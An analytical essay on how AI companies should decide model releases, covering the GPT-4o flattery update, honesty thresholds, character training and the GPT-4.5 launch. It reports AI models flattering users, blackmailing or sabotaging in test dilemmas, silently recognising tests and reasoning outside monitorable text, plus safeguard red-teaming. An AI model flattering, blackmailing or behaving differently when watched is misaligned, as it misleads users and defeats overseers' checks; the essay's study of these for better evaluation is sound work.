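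The testers hadn't named flattery, however. The good results made many other faults less likely, since users would probably have marked down a model that was rude or rambling. That left faults that users enjoy and faults that show up too slowly for a short test. OpenAI also knew that it had just added a reward for pleasing users, which, together with the complaints about tone, was a good reason to test for flattery.

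Such a test needn't take long. A tester could show the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a rival's, and compare its verdicts. Researchers had been studying sycophancy for years. So even a warning that was probably a false alarm could have been worth acting on, because it pointed to a quick test that could have settled the matter.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely and cites the missing sycophancy tests. This criticism depends less on hindsight than Willison's does because, regardless of the testers' record, OpenAI had a written rule against flattery and a known concern about it, but its release process included no test for it.

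### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also planned to have volunteers try models and comment on them before launch, and to list known limitations in release notes. Volunteers' comments may convey more than a thumbs-up, but people who sign up to test software may differ from those who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't focused enough on that kind of use.

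Reports on some later releases cover properties that are even harder to measure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more than they used to.

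Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also examines what happens inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for this. One language model turns the numbers inside the audited model into a short description, and a second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the recovery as accurate as possible. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

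If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good conduct in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A release team would have to do the same before blocking a model because of such descriptions.

### A weight, a blocking condition or a tie-breaker

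OpenAI's promise doesn't specify how strong a qualitative signal must be to block a launch, or how many testers must report it. To apply such a promise, a company has to choose how a rough assessment of a property will affect its decision. It can give the property a weight in an overall score, set a minimum that every model must meet (a blocking condition), or use the property only to choose between models that are otherwise equal (a tie-breaker).

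Model A solves 814 programming tasks and averages 6.0 for honesty, and Model B solves 791 and averages 7.2. The weighted rows below use the formula that shrinks noisy readings. It puts A 1.15 standard deviations ahead on programming and B 1 standard deviation ahead on honesty. In the other rows, the company releases the model with the higher benchmark score unless the honesty rule prevents it.

| Rule for honesty | Setting | Model released |
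|---|---|---|
| Weight | Three times that of programming | B, by 3 to 1.15 |
| Weight | Equal to that of programming | A, by 1.15 to 1 |
| Blocking condition | Average mark of at least 5.5 | A, since both pass |
| Blocking condition | Average mark of at least 6.5 | B, since A fails |
| Blocking condition | Average mark of at least 7.5 | Neither |
| Tie-breaker | Decides if scores are within 10 tasks | A |
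| Tie-breaker | Decides if scores are within 30 tasks | B |

Any of the three rules can pick either model, so a company that announces a blocking condition for honesty commits to very little until it states the minimum. The rules differ more in how they respond to a large gain in another property. If A solved 900 tasks, its lead in programming would be worth 5.45, and the company would release it even with honesty at three times the weight, but a minimum honesty score of 6.5 would still exclude it.

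Using the important good only as a tie-breaker usually gives it the least influence. If only exact ties count, honesty will almost never matter, because two equally able models would get the same score out of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. Counting near-ties as well makes sense when the difference in scores could easily be luck. In April 2025 the testers' impressions of GPT-4o had about as much influence as a tie-breaker, since good figures were enough to override them.

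Blocking conditions work badly with noisy measurements unless someone decides who bears the burden of proof. Suppose honesty averages 6 among candidate models, with a standard deviation of 1. After five testers score models A and B, the best estimates of their honesty are 6.0 and 7.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.41. The chance that true honesty is below 6.5 is about 89% for A and 11% for B.

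A company that releases only models it is 95% sure are above 6.5 would therefore reject both. A company that blocks only models it is 95% sure are below 6.5 would allow both, and would probably release A because of its benchmark score. Both companies could truthfully say they have a minimum of 6.5.

With more testers, the stricter version rejects far fewer honest models. To be 95% sure that a model's true honesty is above 6.5, the company needs an average mark of about 9.3 from one tester, 7.4 from five or 6.9 from twenty. With only one tester, the company would reject nearly every honest model.

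### Whether honesty and safety can be traded for helpfulness

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a weighted sum is the wrong way to handle some properties. Adding up scores makes sense, they say, if the goals can be measured on a common scale, are stable across situations and can legitimately be traded off against each other. But helpfulness shouldn't make up for a breach of privacy, and a false answer shouldn't earn a reward for being reassuring. They treat requirements such as privacy and truthfulness as hard or nearly hard constraints wherever they apply, and let a system pursue helpfulness only within them.

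One of their reasons is that the person who benefits may not be the person who is harmed. If a model discloses a stranger's medical history, the user gets a better answer and the stranger bears the harm. Adding the benefit and the harm together can give a positive total even though the stranger never agreed to the exchange. Another reason is that a single preference score doesn't show why people preferred an answer. They may have liked it because it was more accurate, more polite or more soothing, so a model trained on that score can learn to give soothing answers.

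Optimisation makes weights more dangerous too. If honesty has three times the weight of programming, a gain of three standard deviations in programming skill offsets a loss of one standard deviation in honesty. That gain may look large among this year's models, but if programming skill keeps improving and its value keeps rising in proportion, a later model could be several standard deviations less honest and still have the highest total. A minimum honesty score avoids this problem because gains in other scores don't make it easier to meet.

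Critics of absolute rules can reply that every threshold implies a trade-off at its edge. Suppose a company requires an honesty score of 6.5. It will reject a brilliant model at 6.4 and accept a mediocre one at 6.6, so it treats a 0.2-point difference in honesty as more important than a large difference in ability. Unless it also weighs honesty separately, it gives no credit for honesty above the minimum. A company that refused to trade honesty for anything would set the minimum as high as anyone could achieve, even if the resulting model were useless, so a company that sets it at 6.5 has already given up some honesty for something else.

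Even for rules that seem to allow no exceptions, a company has to decide what failure rate it will accept. It cannot show, for example, that a model will never leak private information. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, a leak in one of every million conversations would mean 500 leaks a week. Lowering that rate would probably require the model to refuse more harmless requests.

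This reply is right about the choice of a threshold, but it doesn't show that a company should weigh honesty again at every release. Managers who set a minimum in January don't yet know which model they will want to release in June, so they are less tempted to decide that its faults are acceptable. A minimum also requires less knowledge than a weight, because the company has to recognise unacceptable dishonesty but doesn't have to decide how much every small improvement is worth.

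The reply also does not refute much of Zhou and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about how a model should choose an answer. A company can train a model never to tell a user a comforting falsehood and still have to compare how often different versions do so, because training is imperfect.

Most companies will need both forms. A minimum can exclude models too dishonest to accept at any level of skill, and a weight can then favour the more honest of the remaining models. With a minimum of 5.5 and a weight of three, the company would release B but would still reject a model with a mark of 4, however many tasks it solved.

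### Training for good character

A company that can't find an honest enough model may try to train one. It then has to know whether the training changed the model's character or only its answers to a test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models. The main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases. The researchers first trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI declined the unethical option. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its values. Finally, they used a quite different set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

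| Extra training | Amount of text, in millions of tokens | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 | 19% |

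In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, so a set of users' dilemmas with ordinary answers was not enough. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations mattered more than the correct choices. That is plausible, but the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways.

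Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best of the experimental models in an earlier version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training close to the test is risky because it removes few problems and makes the rest harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A release review that relied on the blackmail test would have rated the two models about equally well.

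Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. A large set of them cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories resembled the test. In another experiment, the gains from constitutional documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

This result gives some support for instilling good values before applying strong rewards. But the later training was also meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether good values would survive thousands of rewards for solving programming tasks by any means available. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

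Chen and colleagues had more success with training against benchmarks. Their automated researchers worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also improved behaviour on a held-out benchmark and in long audit conversations. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The greater success of this training may be partly because each automated researcher had to raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so a trick that worked on only one benchmark helped less. The failures were also well understood, and public tests for them already existed.

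Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful general assessment. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted the ones whose effects generalised. Their first and most obvious attempt barely worked even on the test it imitated. Their experiments also used older and smaller models, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales.

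Training a model on reasons and character is therefore worth trying, but a developer has little reason to assume that it has worked. The training team's description of its methods shouldn't count as a measurement of the model's honesty. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs evidence from situations that look nothing like the training examples.

### The cost of delay and false alarms

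When a company holds back a model, users wait longer for its improvements, which may include fixes for dangerous faults in the version they already have. If most warnings are false, a company that stops for every one will delay many sound releases for each bad one it prevents.

Suppose a company makes 20 updates a year, and one has a serious fault that the company's tests miss. Its testers warn about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, so in an average year they raise 0.6 true warnings and 3.8 false ones. Investigating a warning takes a week and, if the update is faulty, finds the fault half the time. Reworking an update takes six weeks and removes the fault. The table gives the average yearly delay under three policies, adding up the weeks that each update is delayed.

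| Harm from releasing one faulty update | Ignore warnings | Investigate each for a week, and rework if a fault turns up | Rework every update that gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to 10 weeks' delay | 10 | 13.2 | 30.4 |
| Equal to 50 weeks' delay | 50 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Equal to 100 weeks' delay | 100 | 76.2 | 66.4 |

Investigating the testers' impression is best when faults would do moderate harm, which in this example means the equivalent of about 21 to about 67 weeks. If the harm would be smaller, it is best to ignore the testers, and if it would be larger, it is best to rework the system based on their impression alone.

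If the false-alarm rate were lower, with testers warning about only 5% of sound updates, reworking every update with a warning would already have the lowest cost at 50 weeks, 29.3 against 38.4 for investigating. The company can't know which policy suits it unless it records how its warnings turn out.

The harm also depends on whether the company can undo the release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, which limited the damage, though it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. A developer that lets people download a model can't recall every copy, so it should require less evidence of a problem before it holds back a release.

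False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. Managers who have delayed four sound updates may ignore the fifth warning, and testers who expect blame for a delay may stop giving warnings. A short investigation with a fixed end date reduces both problems, because a tester can raise a doubt without asking anyone to cancel a launch.

### A release review in order

The people involved should commit themselves in writing before they see any results. Otherwise a manager can decide afterwards that the benchmark was the important test all along, and a tester can remember having been more worried than they were. A workable order is:

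1. The training team lists every change since the last version and the bad behaviour each change might encourage. Next to a reward for thumbs-up ratings, it would write "flattery".
2. The person who will make the decision writes down which properties have minimums, which have weights and which only break ties, with a number for each. For each minimum, they state how sure the company must be that a model meets it. They also estimate what a week's delay and a faulty release would cost, and choose a policy for warnings that nobody can explain.
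3. The evaluation team names the tests it will run, the number of runs it will average and the results that would count as failures. Beside each test it lists faults from the first step that the test can't detect. At least one test of character has to be unlike anything in the training data.
4. The testers talk to the new and old versions without knowing which is which, and without seeing any scores. Before speaking to one another, they mark each version, estimate the chance that it has a serious fault, save the conversations that worried them and write down their best guess at the problem.
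5. The decision-maker opens the results, applies the minimums first, then compares the remaining models by weighted score and uses the tie-breakers last.
6. If the testers have warned about something that no test covers, a person outside the product team has a week to turn the warning into a test. The model stays unreleased during that week. If the test finds nothing, the decision-maker follows the policy from step 2.
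7. The company releases the model to a small group first. Staff read a sample of conversations as well as counting approvals. They have already written down what would make them withdraw the model and who can order it.
8. Three months later, someone records whether each warning proved right and whether any serious fault went unnoticed.

For GPT-4o, the first and fourth steps would probably have mattered most. When the testers complained about tone, a note linking the thumbs-up reward to flattery would already have been on file, and under the sixth step someone would have had a week to connect the note to the complaints. The small A/B test was a kind of staged release, but OpenAI judged the results by users' approval and usage, which flattery tends to raise.

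The eighth step supplies the false-alarm rate that OpenAI lacked. A company that makes only a few major updates a year will need years to estimate that rate well. Testers' stated probabilities help, because two testers who both say that the model feels off may put the chance of a fault at 10% and 70%, which are different warnings. The company can also include versions with a known fault and unchanged copies of the old model, without telling testers which is which, and count how often they object to each.

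Anthropic defined success in advance for one of its safety projects. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it was moderately confident of meeting the goal. It then compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

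The criterion was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic judged its own work. A release review has the same weakness if the manager who wants to launch also decides whether the model has met the minimum requirements. Someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the launch date should make that decision.

A full review would be too slow for every minor change, and a company may be tempted to skip it for updates it expects to be small. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A safer way to save time is to run the first and fourth steps for every update, which takes a short list and a day of conversation, and to require the other steps whenever either one reveals a concern.

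## Telling a sound appeal to the unmeasured from an excuse

Suppose the company's manager wants to release Model B, although Model A solved more programming tasks. The manager says B has better judgement, which no test captures. This could be true, since testers notice things that tests miss, as they did with GPT-4o. But the manager could have made the same claim about any model after any result, and nobody could have disproved it.

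The formula value = w_M · M + w_G · G shows why such claims are convenient. However far A leads on M, a large enough lead on G would make B the better model, and if nobody has measured G, the manager can assume that lead. The more important the good, the smaller the lead the manager has to assume. The opposite mistake is to give a good no weight because nobody has measured it.

### The McNamara fallacy

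Writers often call this opposite mistake the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, who ran Ford before he became US Secretary of Defense in 1961. The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich coined the name in a talk about marketing to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971, though most accounts illustrate the fallacy with the Vietnam War. Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club on the same day, which supports the date and place. Kelleher (2021), in *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat* with making the phrase popular. Kelleher dates the book to 1984, but it came out in 1994.

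Yankelovich described four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. They then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, next presume it isn't very important, and finally say it doesn't exist. He had seen something like this at Ford. According to Jono's *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich gave the company research on what small cars meant to people, along with some less significant statistics, and the company kept only the statistics. He summed up the attitude as "Let's measure what we can and forget about the intangibles."

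In Vietnam, American commanders came to use counts of enemy dead as their main measure of progress, and many officers believed that others inflated them. In early 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures left out an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara wrote it down in pencil, then erased it, remarking sarcastically that it couldn't be measured. But interviewers could have asked villagers whom they trusted, and even crude answers would have given commanders information about the war's progress that body counts did not.

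Yankelovich was right to call arbitrary numbers misleading, because a number that someone makes up carries no information. His objection does not extend to a rough measurement with an honest estimate of its error, because a decision-maker can weight it according to its quality.

### When judgement loses to a formula

Psychologists have been comparing experienced judges with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the judges have usually done no better. These results count against a lesson people may draw from the McNamara story, that leaders should trust experienced judges over figures.

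Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the information. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum, combines it. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would get good grades. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

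*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts fared no better against the rules. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is surprising because many people think an interview is the best way to learn what a file leaves out.

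In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted the grade averages of two other students for a particular semester. They knew each student's earlier average and course schedule, and they interviewed one of the two. In one version, the interviewee secretly answered at random, using the first letters of the last two words of each question to choose between yes and no.

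The students' predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual grades when made without an interview and 0.31 when made with one. They would have reached 0.65 by using only the earlier average. Interviewers who had received random answers were as confident in their impressions as those who had received honest ones. In a later experiment, people who knew how the random interviews worked still tended to prefer a random interview to none.

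An extra piece of information can't make predictions worse on average if it gets the right weight. The interviews made predictions worse because the students gave them far too much weight and relied too little on a good predictor they already had. The interviewers were untrained, so professionals might have done better, although experience didn't help the experts in Grove and colleagues' studies.

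These studies test how people combine information, not whether human judgements are worth collecting. A doctor's rating of a patient's mood can go into a formula alongside a blood test. The company can likewise use its testers' marks for honesty and weight them with a formula. The evidence is against having a manager weigh the marks and benchmark scores by intuition.

### Rare facts and badly chosen outcomes

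Defenders of expert judgement reply that a formula can't allow for every decisive fact. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but nobody would rely on that figure after learning that the professor had just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person sees at once that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go.

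This is a good reason to allow exceptions, provided that the people making them can recognise a broken leg. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied this in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendations, and those who appeared to do so more often hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar to other managers' applicants. The researchers didn't assign managers at random, and some of the exceptions may have been right, but overall they seem to have made hiring worse.

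Anyone can check whether a person has a broken leg, and everyone agrees that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. A tester who catches Model A inventing the results of an experiment has found the same kind of fact, and the company should act on it whatever A's average marks are. If the tester reports only that A seems rather cold, the company has only another noisy reading.

Defenders of expert judgment also point out that the studies judge experts by outcomes that somebody happened to record. An interviewer might predict grades badly and still be good at finding students who will enliven a seminar. Hoffman and colleagues judged managers mainly by how long their workers stayed, which isn't the same as how well those workers did their jobs. This objection can be sound, but whoever makes it should name the better outcome and show that the experts predict it. It is a weak defense of the interviewers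 who received random answers, because they may have learned something from a student's manner but can't have learned anything from what the student said.

A formula also needs past cases with known outcomes. If the company has never recorded how honest its models turned out to be, it has no data for estimating the weights, and the studies give it no reason to use a count of programming tasks instead.

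### The dispute over charities

Donors disagree about a similar question. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends programmes such as distributing malaria nets, partly because randomised trials have measured their effects. Critics say this approach favours whatever a trial can measure. *Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot* (Clough, 2015) argues that the approach overlooks effects on public services, which may get worse if the people most likely to demand improvements leave for a charity's school or clinic. *Growth and the Case Against Randomista Development* (Hillebrandt and Halstead, 2020) argues that economic growth has helped poor people far more than the programmes that trials support, and that donors should consider funding research and advocacy that might increase growth, even though nobody can test this with a trial.

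In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why he distrusts very large estimates. A supporter of an untested charity may multiply an enormous benefit by a guessed probability and conclude that the charity does a hundred times as much good as others. Karnofsky treats the result as a noisy estimate and lowers it towards what charities usually achieve.

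A bigger claim can be less persuasive than a smaller one if its error grows with its size. Suppose the true effects of charities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a calculation gives an effect of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The best estimate of the true effect is then X/(1 + X²). A claimed effect of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

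How much an estimate should shrink depends on how widely programmes actually differ. Suppose the average programme does 2 units of good per $1,000. One programme's estimate, from a trial, is 8 units, with an error of about 1. Another's, from a rough calculation, is 80 units, with an error of about 40.

| Standard deviation of true effects among programmes | Best estimate, tested programme | Best estimate, untested programme |
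|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 11.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

A donor should choose the tested programme if they believe that programmes differ only moderately, and the untested one if they believe that the differences are enormous. If a few programmes are thousands of times better than the rest, their effects aren't normally distributed, and very large estimates may need to be shrunk much less towards the average.

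Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that an impressive calculation isn't enough by itself, but not that donors should stick to tested programmes. He didn't conclude that either. In 2016 he defended "hits-based giving" at Open Philanthropy, a funder willing to accept that most of its grants would fail for the sake of a few great successes.

The critics show that the lack of a trial is no evidence that a programme does little good, and that the error of 1 in the example covers only the effects the trial recorded. They still have to show that a particular untested programme is better. Clough's concern about public services could also apply to that programme, and advocacy that speeds up growth may also bring pollution.

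### Questions to ask about an unmeasured good

An appeal to something unmeasured should state which option is better and roughly by how much. Suppose judgement has three times the importance weight of programming and readings of it have a k of 8. A model that is one standard deviation below average in programming needs judgement a third of a standard deviation above average to make up for it. Its reading has to be nine times as large as that, because the best estimate is the reading divided by 1 + k. The testers must therefore place it three standard deviations above average, measured in standard deviations of true judgement. In general,

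reading needed = measured loss × (1 + k) × w_M / w_G

The table keeps the measured loss at one standard deviation and the importance ratio at three.

| Noise ratio k | Reading needed, in standard deviations of the good | Share of all models with a reading at least that high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 32% |
| 8 | 3 | 16% |
| 24 | 8.3 | 5% |
| 80 | 27 | 0.1% |

With a k of 8, a reading of three standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because the errors spread the readings out so much that about one model in six reaches it. But a manager who can say only that the testers quite liked Model B hasn't shown that its reading was that high.

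The manager should also have named the quality before seeing the result. The 16% applies to a single quality chosen in advance. If the manager can choose afterwards among ten independent qualities, all as important as judgement and as hard to measure, the chance that at least one has a high enough reading is 82%. A late objection can still be correct, since people sometimes notice that they care about something only when it is missing. But when the objection comes late, the company needs new readings from testers who haven't heard the argument.

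A third question is whether a bad reading would have counted against the favoured option. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that B has better judgement than A. The testers would praise B's judgement 70% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it isn't. Praise should then raise the manager's estimate from 50% to 64%, and a lack of praise should lower it to 33%. Some managers would accept the praise but dismiss its absence on the grounds that the testers had missed the point. Their confidence in B could only go up, so they would learn nothing from the testers' opinion.

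If B's judgement is better, people who don't know which model they are using should be able to notice. A blinded judge who is only guessing will pick B in at least 15 of 20 comparisons about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a difference. If judges don't reliably pick B, its supporters may say the judges lacked taste. They may be right, since many people can't tell a good translation from a bad one, but they should then name suitable judges before the next trial, and those judges should agree with one another when they are blinded too.

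Even if judges can detect a quality, it may not matter. The company should ask what else would happen if B had better judgement. For example, B's users might have to undo fewer of its decisions, and the company could count how often they do. Analytics' *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014) makes the stronger claim that "everything that matters has observable consequences". That goes a little too far for someone who has to decide now, because some consequences appear only after many years or in a rare emergency. Still, a manager who can't name any consequence has given the company no reason to pay for the quality.

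Finally, the manager has to consider Model A's unmeasured strengths. If nobody has measured the models' judgement, the best estimate for each is the average for models of its kind. That adds the same amount to both totals, so the choice depends on the benchmark. An unmeasured good can favour B only if there is some evidence, even indirect, that B has more of it. For example, if A's engineers earned a bonus for every extra task it solved and B's didn't, A may well have lost more in other respects.

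An appeal that does badly on all of these questions could still be true, but the company has no way to tell it apart from false ones.

### OpenAI's case for GPT-4.5

OpenAI appealed to a partly unmeasured good when it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called the model its largest and best model for chat and said it was more natural to talk to and had greater "EQ", or emotional intelligence. Sam Altman warned in his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*, that the model "won't crush benchmarks" but added that "there's a magic to it I haven't felt before".

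The table gives some of the scores that OpenAI published. One of the models, o3-mini, was smaller and reasoned at length before answering.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |

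GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four, but the much cheaper o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). GPT-4o cost them $2.50 and $10. Fortune (2025) saw the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead. OpenAI's case for the price therefore depended heavily on how the model felt to use.

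OpenAI had cited this good before. In a November 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, it praised an update to GPT-4o for more natural writing, and it described natural conversation as one aim of GPT-4.5's training. But OpenAI already knew the scores when Altman warned about benchmarks, and Mowshowitz has no doubt that the company had hoped for improvement in every respect.

OpenAI did measure the improvement. Its human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the kind of question. These rates correspond to leads of about 48 and 94 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. By comparison, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who recalled that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. The testers' preferences suggest a real but moderate improvement, which is hard to reconcile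 with talk of magic.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts and asked the public to vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. Several of GPT-4.5's supporters replied that the voters had no taste, but that could excuse any vote GPT-4.5 lost. A better objection is that five prompts are very few. If the public preferred GPT-4.5 on 57% of prompts, GPT-4.5 would still lose at least four rounds out of five about 11% of the time. Karpathy himself worried that such informal comparisons used too few examples and left too much room for confirmation bias. Mowshowitz, who thought GPT-4.5 had excellent taste, preferred GPT-4o's answer in three of the rounds and admitted that the result was disappointing.

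OpenAI's use of testers' impressions was also uneven. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported that internal testers found the model "warm, intuitive, and natural". Two months later, in April, the company released an update to GPT-4o even though expert testers felt it was slightly off. Two launches are too few to establish a habit, and in April OpenAI had users' approval to weigh against the testers' concerns. But both launches are what one would expect from a company that gave favourable impressions more weight than unfavourable ones.

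On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two models before they learn the models' names. GPT-4.5 took first place in these blinded comparisons on about 3,200 votes, as Sharma (2025) reported in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* on 3 March. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*, its lead was clearest in longer conversations, which fits OpenAI's claim.

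But it also came first in mathematics, even though o3-mini had solved more than twice as many competition problems. The Arena's users probably ask easier questions, and they may prefer an answer that reads well even if it is not the most reliable. Karpathy thought AI companies had also begun training their models to do well on the Arena, which would make first place there less informative.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which came out the same month, reports a more careful, preregistered experiment. People chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the person. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with 56% for LLaMa-3.1 with the same instructions. GPT-4o reached only 21%, but it didn't have those instructions, so the comparison is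 unfair. The result supports the claim that GPT-4.5 could converse naturally, but it is little evidence for Altman's other claim, that the model gave good advice.

OpenAI's case was weakest when it came to rivals. The company's preference tests compared GPT-4.5 only with its own GPT-4o, while several of the users Mowshowitz quotes found Claude 3.7 Sonnet as good or better, some of them for writing. By 26 March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place on the Arena, about 40 points ahead of GPT-4.5, according to Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. At about the same time OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and Geekflare reported that the new version matched or beat GPT-4.5 on the Arena at a tenth of the price. GPT-4.5's measurable advantage in how it felt to use had lasted less than a month. (The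 Arena measures what people like, though, and OpenAI had to withdraw its next update to GPT-4o for flattery.)

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explained that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important things and cost far less, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4.5 still did better on some tests, including one of following instructions over a long conversation, where it scored 43.8% to GPT-4.1's 38.3%. OpenAI also promised to carry GPT-4.5's creativity, writing quality, humour and nuance into later models. The company evidently thought these qualities were real but not worth what they cost to provide.

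The withdrawal is weak evidence that the original claim was wrong. OpenAI had said at launch that the model was expensive and that it might not keep offering it to developers. Paying ChatGPT users could still choose GPT-4.5 more than a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 27 June as it retired older models that few people used. By then users had much newer models to choose from. Altman said that users had written with unusual passion asking OpenAI never to remove GPT-4.5, but people who didn't care about it had no reason to write.

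OpenAI could have made a stronger case before the launch. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, thought GPT-4.5 was good at critical thinking and coming up with ideas, and pointed out that both can be measured. The company could have asked professional writers to rank unlabelled drafts from GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and published the rankings whichever model won. It could also have predicted how many developers would still be paying for GPT-4.5 three months after launch, at fifteen times GPT-4o's price for output.
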